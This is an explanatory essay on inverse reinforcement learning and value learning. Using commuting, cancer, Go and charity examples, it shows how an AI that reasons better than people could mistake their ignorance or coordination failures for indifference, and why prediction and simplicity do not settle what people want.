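# Can an AI that reasons better than people infer what they want from flawed human behaviour?

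## How preferences are inferred from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for working out what someone wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a rule that scores outcomes, and a machine searches for behaviour that earns a high score. In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer has the behaviour and looks for the scoring rule behind it. Engineers use these methods to teach robots by demonstration and to predict which way drivers will go. Some AI safety researchers hope that an AI could also use them to learn human preferences by watching people, so that nobody would have to write those preferences down. It is much less clear that this works when the AI reasons better than the people it watches. People often fail to get what they want, and an observer can mistake their failures for preferences.

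### Reward function, planner and policy

Suppose a commuter, Ana, can drive to work by the motorway or the coast road. The motorway takes 20 minutes. The coast road takes 30 but has a view of the sea.

A *reward function* is a rule that gives every outcome a number for how much Ana wants it. Hers might take off one point for every ten minutes in the car and add two points for the view. Her *policy* describes what she would do in every situation. She might take the coast road on most days and the motorway when she has an early meeting. Her *planner* is the process, good or bad, that turns the reward function into the policy. It might involve a navigation app, or habit and a guess about the traffic.

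Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), put all of a person's rationality, irrationality and biases in the planner. This separation is useful because two commuters who want the same things will drive differently if one checks the traffic and the other doesn't. It also shows why preferences are hard to infer. An observer sees only behaviour, usually a small part of the policy, and must assume something about the planner to work out the reward function.

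In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), one of the first papers on the problem, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell made the simplest assumption, that the planner is perfect and the observed behaviour is therefore the best available. Even then, they found that many reward functions fit any given behaviour. A reward function that gives zero to everything always fits, because it makes every action equally good. As a rule of thumb for choosing among the candidates, they preferred the reward functions under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

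A further problem is that people behave inconsistently. Suppose Ana takes the coast road nine mornings out of ten and the motorway on the tenth, for no reason. A perfect planner with a fixed preference for the coast road would never take the motorway. Anyone who assumes that Ana plans perfectly must therefore conclude that she is indifferent between the two roads, when in fact she prefers the coast road.

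### Weighing the candidates

The way out is to let people make mistakes and to deal in probabilities. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), combined prior knowledge with the evidence of a person's actions to get a probability for each possible reward function, where earlier methods had picked out one. The observer starts with a prior, meaning a probability for each candidate reward function before seeing anything. It then asks how likely the observed action would be if that candidate were the true one. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that the results add up to one, gives the updated probabilities. In symbols, with R for a reward function:

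P(R | action) ∝ P(action | R) × P(R)

The first term on the right is where the planner comes in, because how likely Ana is to take the coast road depends both on what she wants and on how well she acts on it. The usual choice here is *noisy rationality*, also called Boltzmann rationality. It is the assumption that better actions get chosen more often, with random slips. The probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value times a number β (beta):

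P(action | R) = exp(β × value of the action) / sum of exp(β × value) over all the options

The *rationality parameter* β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. At zero every option is equally likely, so the person is choosing at random and her behaviour carries no information about what she wants. As β gets very large, she picks the best option almost without fail, and the formula turns back into the assumption of a perfect planner. (A negative β would describe someone who tends to pick the worse option, which is a strange sort of person but a legitimate value.)

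Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, derives the exponential form of the Boltzmann formula from Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose the observer knows only that a person falls short of the best available reward by some average amount. Many patterns of choice would produce that shortfall. The Boltzmann formula gives the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that assumes nothing further about how the person errs, and each size of shortfall corresponds to a single value of β. This is a good argument for the formula when the observer knows nothing else about the person's mistakes, but it is weaker when the observer knows more, such as that people tend to err in one particular direction.

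Ana's case illustrates the procedure. The observer considers two candidate accounts of her preferences and gives each a prior of one half. On the first, she cares only about time, so the motorway is worth −2 and the coast road −3. On the second, she also values the view at two points, so the motorway is still worth −2 but the coast road is worth −1. In this example, β is 1.

One morning she takes the coast road. The probability of that is about 27% under the time-only candidate and about 73% under the candidate that includes the view. Since the priors were equal, the observer now puts the probability that she likes the view at 73%. A second morning on the coast road raises this to 88%, and five in a row raise it past 99%. If she takes the motorway on one of the five, it is still about 95%. Because the formula allows for noise in her choices, one slip lowers the observer's confidence without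 overturning the conclusion.

The prior matters less than one might fear. An observer who began by giving only 10% to the view would reach 94% after the same five mornings on the coast road. The choice of β matters a good deal more:

| Assumed β | Chance of picking the better road | Belief that Ana likes the view after five coast-road mornings, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 62% |
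| 1 | 73% | 99% |
| Very large | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

An observer learns Ana's preferences slowly if it assumes she is a careless driver. If it assumes she never makes mistakes, it becomes certain after one morning, but it can't explain her behaviour the first time she chooses differently, because both candidate preferences give that combination of mornings a probability of zero.

The probabilities in the formula depend only on the product of β and the difference in value, so doubling every reward and halving β leaves the predictions unchanged. From this one choice, an observer therefore can't distinguish someone who cares a great deal about the view but chooses carelessly from someone who cares a little and chooses carefully. To tell them apart, the observer needs other evidence about how reliable the person is.

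Still, the method gets the ordinary preference right. The observer correctly comes to believe that Ana likes the view. This works because she and the observer know the same things: that there are two roads, how long each one takes and which one runs beside the sea. The values the observer puts into the formula are therefore the ones Ana was acting on.

### Taxi drivers and dots in mazes

Choosing between two roads for a commute is a single decision, but most behaviour is a long chain of decisions, and the value of each step depends on what comes after it. A common approach is to score an action by the total reward the person can expect if she takes it now and acts optimally afterwards. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still bases its model on this score, called the optimal Q-value, along with a prior over rewards and a rationality coefficient β. The model allows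 the person to make a mistake at any step, but it makes the strong assumption that she chooses as though she knew how much reward to expect from acting optimally afterwards.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the exponential to whole routes instead of single turns. For example, three equally good routes might connect two places, with two of them sharing their first stretch of road. Applying the exponential to each turn gives the driver a 50% chance of taking each option at the first fork, so the separate route has a probability of 50% and the other two have 25% each. That makes little sense if the driver likes all three equally. Applying it to whole routes gives each a probability of one third.

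They tested the method on GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. The road map had over 300,000 segments. The model described each route by 22 counts, such as miles of interstate, miles of local road and number of hard left turns, and learned a weight for each. They then used it to predict 7,403 trips it had not been trained on, given only the start and the destination. On average, its most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's real one, and on 53% of trips the two matched for at least nine-tenths of the way. Assuming that drivers take the fastest route scored 72% and 43%. Learning the drivers' preferences therefore improved the predictions, though by less than one might expect from so much data, and close to half of the trips still fell short of the nine-tenths match. These scores measure how well the model predicts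 routes, not whether the learned weights reflect what the drivers would say they care about.

Psychologists arrived at the same mathematics by trying to explain how people understand each other. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed 16 people short animations of a dot, described as an intelligent alien, moving through a maze towards one of three goals. They stopped each clip partway and asked which goal the dot was heading for. Every maze had a wall in the way, and some of the walls had a gap. When the dot went round a wall it could have gone through, people rated the goal on the far side of the gap as less likely, because a dot heading there would have taken the shortcut.

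A Bayesian model with noisy rationality, in which the dot could occasionally change its goal, matched people's ratings with a correlation of 0.97. In a second experiment, people judged the dot's earlier goals after seeing its whole path, and the correlation was 0.95. A crude rule, that the dot wants whatever it last moved towards, did nearly as well, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.91. In the first experiment, the model's advantage came mainly from a few clips in which the early part of the path held information that the latest step did not.

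A simpler version of the model, which allowed the dot only one fixed goal, did worse. It could explain a detour only as noise, and it fitted people's ratings best with β at 0.5. The version that allowed changes of goal fitted ratings of the same clips best with β at 2, which implies less noise. How much error an observer finds in someone's behaviour therefore depends on how many kinds of goal the observer considers.

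Baker and colleagues also assumed that the dot knew its whole environment, so its beliefs about the maze were true. Ana and her observer met this condition. The assumption is reasonable in a small maze, and Baker and colleagues describe it as a special case of a more general theory in which the observer would have to infer beliefs too.

### Other kinds of evidence

The formula can also use behaviour other than demonstrations. Milli treats almost anything a person does as a choice from a set of options, including options nobody spelled out. Someone who switches a robot off has chosen not to leave it running, so the robot can infer that whatever it was about to do was worse than stopping. Even a row of neatly aligned shoes by the front door is evidence of what people want, because somebody took the trouble to align them.

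In the simplest case, a person compares two pieces of behaviour and picks the better one. The probability of picking the first is exp(β × its reward) divided by the sum of that quantity for both. The example of Ana's two roads used this formula, and economists and psychologists had versions of it in the 1950s. Developers now use the same kind of formula to train language models. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer fits a reward model, usually a neural network, so that the answers people picked tend to get higher scores.

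An observer that asks a person to compare options knows what the options were, because it showed them to her. When she gives a demonstration instead, the observer has to guess what her options were, and the standard guess is that she was choosing among every course of action she could have demonstrated. Milli warns that an observer that assumes the wrong set of options may well infer the wrong reward.

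### Why infer preferences at all

One alternative to inferring preferences is to write them down. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) argues that the more capable the machine is, the worse this goes wrong. He discusses an old proposal to build an AI that seeks out signs of human happiness, such as smiling faces and cheerful voices. A world full of cheap animatronic dolls would score highest on that rule. A very capable machine would be useful because it can find plans that its programmers never imagined, but the same ability lets it find outcomes that satisfy a badly written rule in ways nobody wanted. Soares therefore favours having the machine learn what to value, with inverse reinforcement learning as one way to do so. He adds that a machine clever enough to work out what people intended would still have to be built to act on it.

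The other way is to copy what people do without inferring why they do it. This is enough for many tasks. According to Mindermann and Armstrong, a reward function is better when the machine has to work in a new environment, when people need to be able to interpret it, or when it has to outperform them. For example, if Ana moves to another city, a copy of her old turns is useless, but an assistant can still use her willingness to travel ten minutes longer for a view of the water to choose a road for her.

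For a very capable AI, the most important case is outperforming people. To find Ana a better route than the ones she already drives, her navigation app needs a standard of "better" that her driving doesn't already meet. Similarly, people have not found a general cure for cancer, so an AI that only copied them would not find one either. Before an AI could look for a cure, it would have to learn from people's behaviour that they want one, even though they have never found one.

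## How a better reasoner can mistake failure for indifference

Suppose a new road opens overnight between Ana's home and her office. It is faster than the motorway and has the same view of the sea as the coast road. Ana hasn't heard about it, so in the morning she takes the coast road as usual. Her navigation app already has the new road on its map. If the app assumes that she is choosing among all the roads on its map, it will treat her choice as a rejection of a route that is faster and just as scenic. It could then infer that she made a mistake, or that she cares less about time and scenery than it had estimated.

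With roads, the mistake is small and doesn't last, because Ana will probably hear about the new one within a week. It becomes serious when an AI can see options that nobody has found. Most people would explain the lack of a general cure for cancer by saying that cancer is hard to cure. An AI that knew the cure could explain it differently, by concluding that people don't much mind cancer. (Soares also writes about cancer and superintelligence, but in his example people have given the machine the job of finding a cure, so it has no need to wonder whether they want one.)

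### The inference, premise by premise

The AI needs five premises to get there:

1. A sequence of actions leading to a cure was physically open to people.
2. The AI can see that sequence, and it values actions by what it knows.
3. People choose by those same values, with random slips.
4. Humanity is a single agent.
5. People did not take the actions.

It concludes that people do not much care whether anyone cures cancer.

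"Physically open" is a weak condition. Anyone standing in front of a combination lock can dial the right number, in the sense that nothing physically stops them. If some compound cures cancer and an ordinary laboratory could make it, then chemists have been free to make it all along. Cancer is many diseases and may have no single cure, but the same reasoning applies to any problem with an undiscovered solution.

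An AI can also reasonably value actions by what it knows when it is making its own plans. An AI that knows the cure should rate the first step towards it very highly, because it knows what to do next. The optimal Q-value scores actions this way.

The AI goes wrong when it uses the same score to predict what people will do. A chemist who doesn't know the later steps has no reason to make the first compound rather than any of countless others, so she would be sensible to make something else. But the AI expects her to favour that compound as strongly as it would. If she doesn't make it, and a random slip is too unlikely an explanation, the AI can only conclude that she doesn't value the outcome. It mistakes her ignorance for indifference because it falsely assumes that people choose by its scores, which depend on knowledge they may not have.

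Economists have long made a milder version of this assumption when they infer people's preferences from their choices, a method known as revealed preference. Gorman (2022) points out that this method assumes people decide rationally, when irrelevant changes in how a choice is presented can sway them. The cancer inference depends on a stronger assumption, that people are roughly rational and also know everything the AI knows.

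It also treats every option that people didn't take as one they considered and rejected. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes how few of their options people consider. They commit to a large goal, such as writing an essay, and then choose among subtasks like drafting the introduction. They don't consider every possible sequence of words, starting from "aardvark aardvark aardvark". Rohin Shah makes the same point about himself in his summary of Russell's book for the *Alignment Newsletter*. He wasn't considering whether to become a fireman while he wrote the summary, so it would be odd to infer from his writing it that he had considered firefighting and rejected it.

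The AI's false assumption that people know where each action leads also spoils the evidence from their attempts to cure cancer, such as building research hospitals and running drug trials. Suppose you watch a man open every drawer in his kitchen while his keys lie on the table. If you assume he knows where the keys are, you can't conclude that he is searching for them, and you might decide that he likes opening drawers. Similarly, the AI assumes people knew that a failed drug trial would fail, so it counts the trial as effort with no benefit. The trial would be worth the same to people whether or not they wanted a cure, so it gives the AI no reason to favour either account.

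### What the formula gives

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose the AI considers two accounts of what people want. If they care about cancer, taking the path to the cure is worth 10 points more than carrying on as before. If they are indifferent, the two are worth the same. The AI starts out 99% sure that people care, and it assumes noisy rationality with β = 1. Then it observes that people carried on as before.

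P(carry on | they care) = 1 / (1 + e¹⁰) ≈ 0.000045

P(carry on | they are indifferent) = 1/2

Updated belief that they care = (0.99 × 0.000045) / (0.99 × 0.000045 + 0.01 × 0.5) ≈ 0.009

One observation lowers the AI's probability that people care from 99% to about 0.9%. Indifferent people would carry on half the time, whereas people who cared and could see a gain of 10 points would carry on and pass it up only about once in 22,000 times.

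The 10 points in this calculation assume that the AI is certain the path works. A weaker AI might see only a promising compound. If it thought the compound had an even chance of working, it would value the path at 5 points. An AI that could see no more in the compound than the chemists did would value it at about zero. Everything else can stay the same:

| Chance the AI gives the path of working | Value of the path to people who care | AI's belief that people care, after they carry on |
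|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 99% |
| 20% | 2 | 96% |
| 50% | 5 | 57% |
| 80% | 8 | 6% |
| 100% | 10 | 0.9% |

The *ability gap* is the difference between what the AI could find or work out and what the people it observes could. When there is no gap, the AI sees nothing that people missed, so its belief about what they want doesn't change. As the gap widens, the missed opportunity looks better to the AI, and passing it up looks more deliberate. The AI in the table that is best able to provide the cure is therefore also the most confident that nobody wants it.

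A sceptic could fairly object that the result depends on which options the AI thinks people have. With only two options, someone choosing at random would have an even chance of choosing the cure. If there were a million other things to do, each worth the same as carrying on, people would miss the cure almost every time through random slips alone, and the AI would remain about 99% confident that they care.

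But 10 points is very little for a cure for cancer, given that Ana's view of the sea was worth two. If the cure is worth 30 points, the belief falls to about one in 100,000, even with the million alternatives. The value, unlike the number of alternatives, goes into an exponential, so large enough stakes will outweigh a very long list of options.

### Lee Sedol's losing moves

AI overtook people at Go in 2016, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest human players, in four of five games. According to Robohub's *Google's Go-playing AI system beat Korean grandmaster 4 out of 5 games* (2016), Lee said afterwards that he hadn't expected to lose and regretted the result.

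In his TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell (2017) used the match to make the point about inference. Lee took an action that lost the game, but "that doesn't mean he wanted to lose." Russell said that a machine needs a model of human thinking, including people's computational limits, to make sense of what Lee did. Five years later he made the same point with chess. When one human player loses to another, the loser has made a mistake at some point, a move after which the loss was forced. A machine that saw this move and assumed perfect rationality might well conclude that the player preferred to lose.

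Nobody would make this mistake about a game, because everyone knows the object is to win. Outside games, people's goals aren't set by rules. An AI trying to learn what people want from medicine doesn't already know the answer, so it can't use it to correct its reading of their behaviour.

Go also shows how a stronger observer can find failures that a weaker one can't see. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, discussed the match while it was under way, in a comment that the Future of Life Institute published. Professional players who had analysed the first two games thought the position favoured Lee until the flow of play shifted. Yudkowsky suggested that they might have misread the board, and that Lee could have been slowly losing ground all along through slightly imperfect moves that led to positions that looked even to human experts. After Lee won the fourth game, Yudkowsky added a note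 that this partly undercut what he had written. But if Lee was losing ground in this way, a spectator of his own strength would see a balanced game, while a much stronger one might see him giving away a little on move after move. If the stronger spectator judged Lee by its own standard, it would count each of these moves as some evidence that he wasn't trying to win.

An AI that knows people are limited may still not use that knowledge when interpreting their choices. The calculation above allows for human limits only through β.

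### Why a lower β does not fix it

People routinely allow for ability when they judge what someone wanted. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, give the example of two law students who fail the same final exam. One has a poor memory and reads slowly, so people would naturally think he wanted to pass but couldn't. The other is known for her excellent memory and reads fast, so her failure suggests that she wasn't very motivated.

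The difference comes from how often each student would fail if they were trying. Suppose, with invented figures, that an examiner starts out 90% sure that each student wants to pass. The slow student would fail half the time if he wanted to pass and 90% of the time if he didn't. After he fails, the examiner should still be 83% sure that he wanted to pass. The gifted student would fail 1% of the time if she wanted to pass and half the time if she didn't. After she fails, the examiner should be only 15% sure that she wanted to pass. In the cancer inference, the AI treats all of humanity like the gifted student, because it judges people by what it could have done itself.

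The natural correction is to treat people as less able by lowering β in the formula. This works at first. With β at 0.1, people who care about cancer would carry on as before 27% of the time, so the failure is unsurprising and the AI's belief that they care stays near 98%.

In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2018), Hadfield-Menell, who worked on this problem with Russell, describes a trade-off. A machine that assumes people are more rational learns more from what they do and so can help them more, but it can behave quite badly if it assumes too much rationality. He suggests that it may be best to underestimate people's rationality somewhat, without getting them totally wrong.

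But a β of 0.1 predicts people's behaviour badly in nearly every other case. If an everyday choice is worth 3 points, such as taking an umbrella when it is pouring, people with a β of 0.1 would get it right only 57% of the time, barely better than chance. With a β of 1, they would get it right 95% of the time, and any AI that watches people in the rain will see that this is closer to what they do.

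So let the AI learn β from what it sees. It starts with equal weight on 0.1 and 1, is 99% sure that people care about cancer, and knows that they have not cured it. It then watches some everyday choices, each worth 3 points, and people make every one of them correctly:

| Everyday choices observed, all correct | AI's belief that people care about cancer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 96% |
| 5 | 80% |
| 10 | 26% |
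| 20 | 1% |

Before it sees any everyday choices, the AI does fairly well. It explains the missing cure by supposing that people are unreliable, and it still believes that they care. But 20 correct everyday choices, such as remembering an umbrella, favour the higher β by about 25,000 to 1. The AI concludes that people choose too carefully to have missed a cure by accident, and it becomes almost sure that they are indifferent to cancer.

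The AI's arithmetic is right, so the fault must be in the model. It uses a single β to describe how reliable people are at everything, although their reliability varies greatly between tasks. In this formula, only the difference in value between the options makes one choice easier than another. With β at 1, people are 95% reliable when 3 points are at stake and more than 99.99% reliable when 10 are. The formula therefore makes people most reliable where the stakes are highest, however hard the problem is. For curing cancer, this is close to the opposite of the truth. Critch and Krueger write that a good model of a decision-maker with limited computing power should predict which decisions are too hard for it and which are easy enough to get right. β can't do this because it contains no information about the task.

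Keeping β at 0.1 and ignoring the umbrellas would protect the AI only temporarily if it counted each year without a cure as a new decision to carry on. It would be 98% sure that people care after one year, but only 17% sure after ten, because ten independent slips in the same direction are unlikely even for careless people. But the failures aren't independent, since a chemist who doesn't know the cure this year probably won't know it next year either.

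The AI could instead use a separate β for each kind of task. The umbrellas would then no longer affect its view of cancer research, and its belief would go back to the 96% in the first row. But it would need evidence, besides people's failures, of how hard each task is for them.

### Humanity as a single agent

Nobody decided to leave cancer uncured, although the calculation so far has treated people as if they had made that decision together. A chemist can run the next experiment, a patient can join a trial, and a voter can support a party that promises more research money, but none of them can simply choose to cure cancer.

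Methods of inverse reinforcement learning usually start from one person, so an AI that applies them to the whole historical record in effect assumes that one person produced it. Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues proposed a formal setting with one human and one robot, in which the human knows the goal and the robot has to learn it. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about research on AI risk, he called this the simplest base case and said that the real situation involves many people, changing goals and a great deal of missing information.

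This assumption would give the wrong answer even without an ability gap. Suppose ten million people all want a cure and know how to make it. Each would gain 10 points from the cure and lose 1 point by contributing money towards it, and each contribution raises the chance of success by one in ten million. For a person who thinks only of her own health, contributing brings an expected gain of a millionth of a point and a certain loss of 1 point, so she isn't making a mistake by keeping her money. If everyone does the same, there is no cure, though everyone would have been 9 points better off if they had all contributed. An AI that treats them as a single agent sees that agent turn down 90 million points. Under noisy rationality, no plausible β would explain that as an accident, so the AI concludes that the agent must not want a cure.

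The error therefore grows with the number of people as well as with the ability gap. Each additional person who would benefit makes humanity's supposed choice look worse without changing the choice each person faces.

Economists call this kind of situation a market failure. Critch and Krueger quote Matheny on the risk of human extinction, where an individual who pays to reduce the risk "enjoys no perceptible benefit" from doing so. Cancer fits this description less well, since a company with a patent on a cure could make a fortune. But the description does fit parts of the work on cancer, such as basic research that anyone can use, or publishing the results of failed trials.

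Many people care about others too. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell writes one person's overall utility as her own well-being plus a "caring factor" times someone else's. This can be extended to ten million strangers. A one-in-ten-million chance of giving 10 points to each of them is worth 10 points in total, so someone who weighs a stranger's well-being at more than a tenth of her own would find it worthwhile to give up 1 point for that chance. If a person keeps her money, the AI may therefore learn that she gives strangers less than a tenth of the weight she gives herself, but she could still want a cure.

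In other cases, the group's failure doesn't even show that much. Suppose three laboratories each hold one part of a cure. A laboratory loses 1 point by sharing its part, and each gains 10 if all three share. A laboratory that expects the other two to share will share too, for a net gain of 9. One that expects them to hold back will also hold back, because otherwise it would lose a point for nothing. Both outcomes are stable, and the laboratories want the same things in each, so whether the cure appears depends on what they expect of one another. An AI that treated them as one agent would see it refuse a net gain of 27 points. With β at 1 and a prior of 99%, the probability it gave to their wanting the cure would fall below one in a billion.

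The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem, which Russell discusses in the same book, about how an agent should act on behalf of a population. Under fairly weak conditions, the agent must maximise a weighted sum of what the population's members want. The theorem gives no reason to expect that the population, left to itself, will act like such an agent, and the three laboratories show how badly it can fail to. The theorem therefore doesn't support the premise by showing that humanity has a reward function of its own for an AI to infer.

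Russell also notes that the theorem assumes everyone starts with the same beliefs about the facts. When people's beliefs differ, the weight on each person has to shift over time, in proportion to how well that person's beliefs match what happens. Cancer researchers disagree about which treatments are promising, so even an agent that served all of them faithfully would not behave as if it had one fixed set of weights. An AI would therefore be wrong to look for a single, unchanging reward function behind such a group.

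The AI could instead consider what each person could do, what they would have had to give up to do it, and what they expected everyone else to do. This requires much more information than the fact that there is no cure, but some of it is easy to get. If the director of one laboratory writes to ask the other two whether they would share their parts, her letter is better evidence of what she wants than the lack of a cure is.

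## Why predicting people does not settle what they want

The most serious objection to the cancer inference is that an AI that could find a cure for cancer could surely also work out that people don't know one. It would have read the chemists' papers, so it would know what they believed when they chose their experiments. It would predict that nobody makes the crucial compound this year. It would also predict that if somebody published the recipe, hospitals would start using it as soon as they could. An AI that thought people were fully informed and indifferent to a cure would get this second prediction wrong. A good predictor would therefore abandon that account of people and avoid the crude version of the mistake.

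The objection is right about prediction, but an AI could predict people's behaviour perfectly and still be unable to tell which of their actions are mistakes.

Suppose Victor gives money to cancer charities at gala dinners, where other people can see him, and has never looked up which charities fund good research. He may want a cure and be careless about how to get one, or he may want to look generous and be good at it. An AI could predict all his future donations, and everything he would say about them, without knowing which explanation is right. It needs to know in order to help him, because it should direct his money to better laboratories if he wants a cure, but find him a more prominent gala if he wants to look generous.

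### The easy goal inference problem

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, isolated this difficulty by imagining an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The observer can predict the person perfectly by using the table, but its task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano called this the *easy goal inference problem* because real observers have far less to work with, and he considered it wide open.

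The table also contains what Victor would say if someone asked him what he wants, but his answers to his wife, to a reporter, and to someone asking after a friend's funeral may well conflict. Mindermann and Armstrong cite evidence that even the order of the questions affects how people describe their own values. To choose among Victor's answers, the observer has to decide which are mistaken, which is the problem it started with.

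Christiano made the problem so easy because he expected ordinary progress in AI to produce good predictors of human behaviour anyway, and he wanted to know what would remain to be solved after that. He accepts that existing methods work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people act almost rationally and a simple account of their errors is roughly right. He doubts they would work for designing a city or running a company.

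Predictive accuracy, which engineers usually use to choose between models, is the wrong test of whether a model has inferred what someone wants. A perfectly accurate model of Lee Sedol would have played the same losing moves against AlphaGo that he did. In Christiano's words, perfect accuracy leads "exactly to human mimicry and no farther." To do better than the person it learned from, a machine needs a way to determine which parts of his behaviour to keep and which to change. The *error model* provides this. It is the part of an inference method that describes how people fall short of their own preferences. Victor's charitable giving has no rules that settle what counts as a mistake, as Go does, so any conclusion about what he wants depends on the error model. Two error models can predict his cheques equally well and still imply different preferences.

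### Imitators that beat the people they imitate

The claim that imitation goes no further than human ability looks doubtful now that language models, which learn largely by imitating human text, know more subjects than any one writer. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, describes five ways in which an imitator can come out ahead:

- It can average away people's random errors.
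- It can answer each question like the specialists who usually write about it.
- It can combine facts that no single person has put together.
- It may start with better assumptions about what patterns to expect, and so notice regularities that people missed in their own observations.
- It can use knowledge that people can't put into words. Someone may recognise a persuasive essay without being able to write one, and a machine that has learned her judgement can search for the essay she would rate highest.

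Combining facts is the least obvious of these. Suppose a cake scores 8 out of 10 with tasters. One baker knows that the score drops to 4 without the sugar, and another knows that it drops to 6 without the butter, but neither has tried leaving out both. If the effects add up, a machine trained on both bakers' notes can work out that a cake without sugar or butter would score 8 − 4 − 2 = 2, which neither baker knew enough to predict.

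Experiments have confirmed that models can outperform the people they imitate. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on chess transcripts and found that it sometimes played better than every player in its data. The improvement came from low-temperature sampling, which makes the model choose its most probable move more often than it would if it sampled moves in proportion to their probabilities.

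Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, did something similar with facts about an invented world. They simulated 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts and were wrong about the rest, then trained a small language model on what the experts wrote. When the model gave its most probable answer, it was right more than 80% of the time. On a typical question, about 20 experts give the right answer and the other 80 give many different wrong ones, so the right answer is the most common.

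These results don't contradict Christiano, who was describing a perfect model of one person. Cunningham's own mathematics leads to the same conclusion in that case. If one person writes down everything she has observed, without noise, and the machine starts from the same assumptions as she did, it will answer every question exactly as she would, including the ones she gets wrong.

Averaging over many people also relies on an unstated error model. It assumes that what people have in common is correct and that their disagreements are errors. Abreu and colleagues point out that non-experts often share misconceptions, which a majority vote will preserve. If nearly everyone underestimates how long a building project will take, the most common estimate will be too low.

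Averaging people's preferences can go wrong even if nobody has made a mistake. Suppose 60% of commuters prefer the motorway and 40% prefer the coast road. An imitator that always gives the most probable answer will send everybody down the motorway, against the preference of 40% of them. The same method would have removed some noise if the question had been one of fact, but here it ignores real differences in what people want.

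In both experiments, doing better than people was measured by a standard that didn't depend on people's opinions. In chess, the standard was who won the game. Abreu and colleagues had a complete list of the true facts, but there is no such list for what Victor wants.

Cunningham's point about knowledge that people can't put into words is more promising for inferring preferences, because it relies on how people judge results rather than how they produce them. He cites a model that learned from people's ratings of summaries. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, although he warns that the human writers may have been aiming at something else. A developer who uses ratings this way assumes that people make fewer mistakes when they judge than when they act. That is often sensible, but if people tend to overrate a certain kind of answer, a machine that searches for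 high ratings will tend to find such answers.

Imitation could therefore widen the ability gap without telling an AI which human choices were mistakes.

### Three explanations of the same behaviour

Mindermann and Armstrong's 2018 paper made the difficulty precise. Like Christiano, they assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy, π. A *planner-reward pair* consists of a planner, p, and a reward function, R. The pair is *compatible* with the policy if the planner, given that reward function, produces exactly that policy, so that p(R) = π. The observer must find the right pair among the compatible ones.

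Armstrong's post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes a man with two buttons in front of him and another person who holds a switch. The man keeps pressing the left button until the other person flips the switch, then keeps pressing the right one. Another flip sends him back to the left. This is a complete description of his behaviour, and it fits at least three ordinary stories. He may want to press the left button, in which case the switch is something like coercive brain surgery. He may want to press the right one, in which case the switch frees him from a tiresome social obligation. Or the switch may change which button he enjoys.

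Stranger explanations fit just as well:

| Planner | Reward function | His mistakes | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational: takes the action worth most | 1 point for the button he presses, 0 for the other | None | Let him carry on |
| Fully anti-rational: takes the action worth least | −1 point for the button he presses, 0 for the other | Every press | Make him press the other button |
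| Indifferent: follows a fixed list of actions and ignores rewards | 0 for everything | None | Nothing, since he doesn't care |

All three pairs predict every press correctly, so watching him for longer will never tell us which is right. The indifferent planner causes the most trouble because it ignores rewards, which makes it compatible with any reward function, including one on which the man wants above all to cure cancer. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

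As a result, an AI meant to help someone could fall far short of what that person wants. Suppose its possible courses of action score from −10 to 10 on some reward function, and it chooses one that scores 4, which is 6 points short of the best. If the person's preferences are exactly the opposite, the same choice scores −4 and is 14 points short. The two shortfalls always add up to 20, so one of them must be at least 10. Whatever the AI does, it can't rule out a reward function on which its shortfall is at least half the largest possible. A reviewer for NIPS (2018), the machine learning conference where the paper appeared, objected that Everitt and colleagues had already proved this part, and said the new and important result was the one about simplicity.

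The same behaviour can also have two readings without the observer inventing any strange planners. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes a perfectly rational person who must choose between options she can't rank. She may pick one today and the other tomorrow, which makes her look much like someone who has a preference but keeps making mistakes.

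### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists can always invent absurd theories that fit their data, and they deal with this by preferring simple ones. The explanations in the table may seem just as absurd, but Mindermann and Armstrong found that a preference for simplicity doesn't make it possible to infer what people want, though they had expected that it might.

Here, the complexity of an explanation is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. The argument has four steps.

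1. Any compatible pair can generate the person's behaviour, since one only has to run the planner on the reward function. So no compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour.
2. Each pair in the table consists of that program plus a few extra lines, such as "give a point to whatever he does" and "do whatever earns the most points." All three are therefore about as short as a compatible pair can be.
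3. Anyone can take a compatible pair, reverse the reward function, and have the planner pursue the reverse of whatever it is given. The behaviour stays the same, and the program grows by little more than two minus signs. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a person who wants something from a person who wants the opposite and is hopeless at getting it.
4. The true pair is probably longer than the pairs in the table, because it also has to say which actions are mistakes and how bad they are.

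In the button example, a program for the man's behaviour needs only one line: press left if the number of flips is even, and right if it is odd. Suppose he actually wants to press left, and the switch forces him to press right when the number is odd. An explanation that includes this has to add that he presses right against his will, and nothing he does reveals that.

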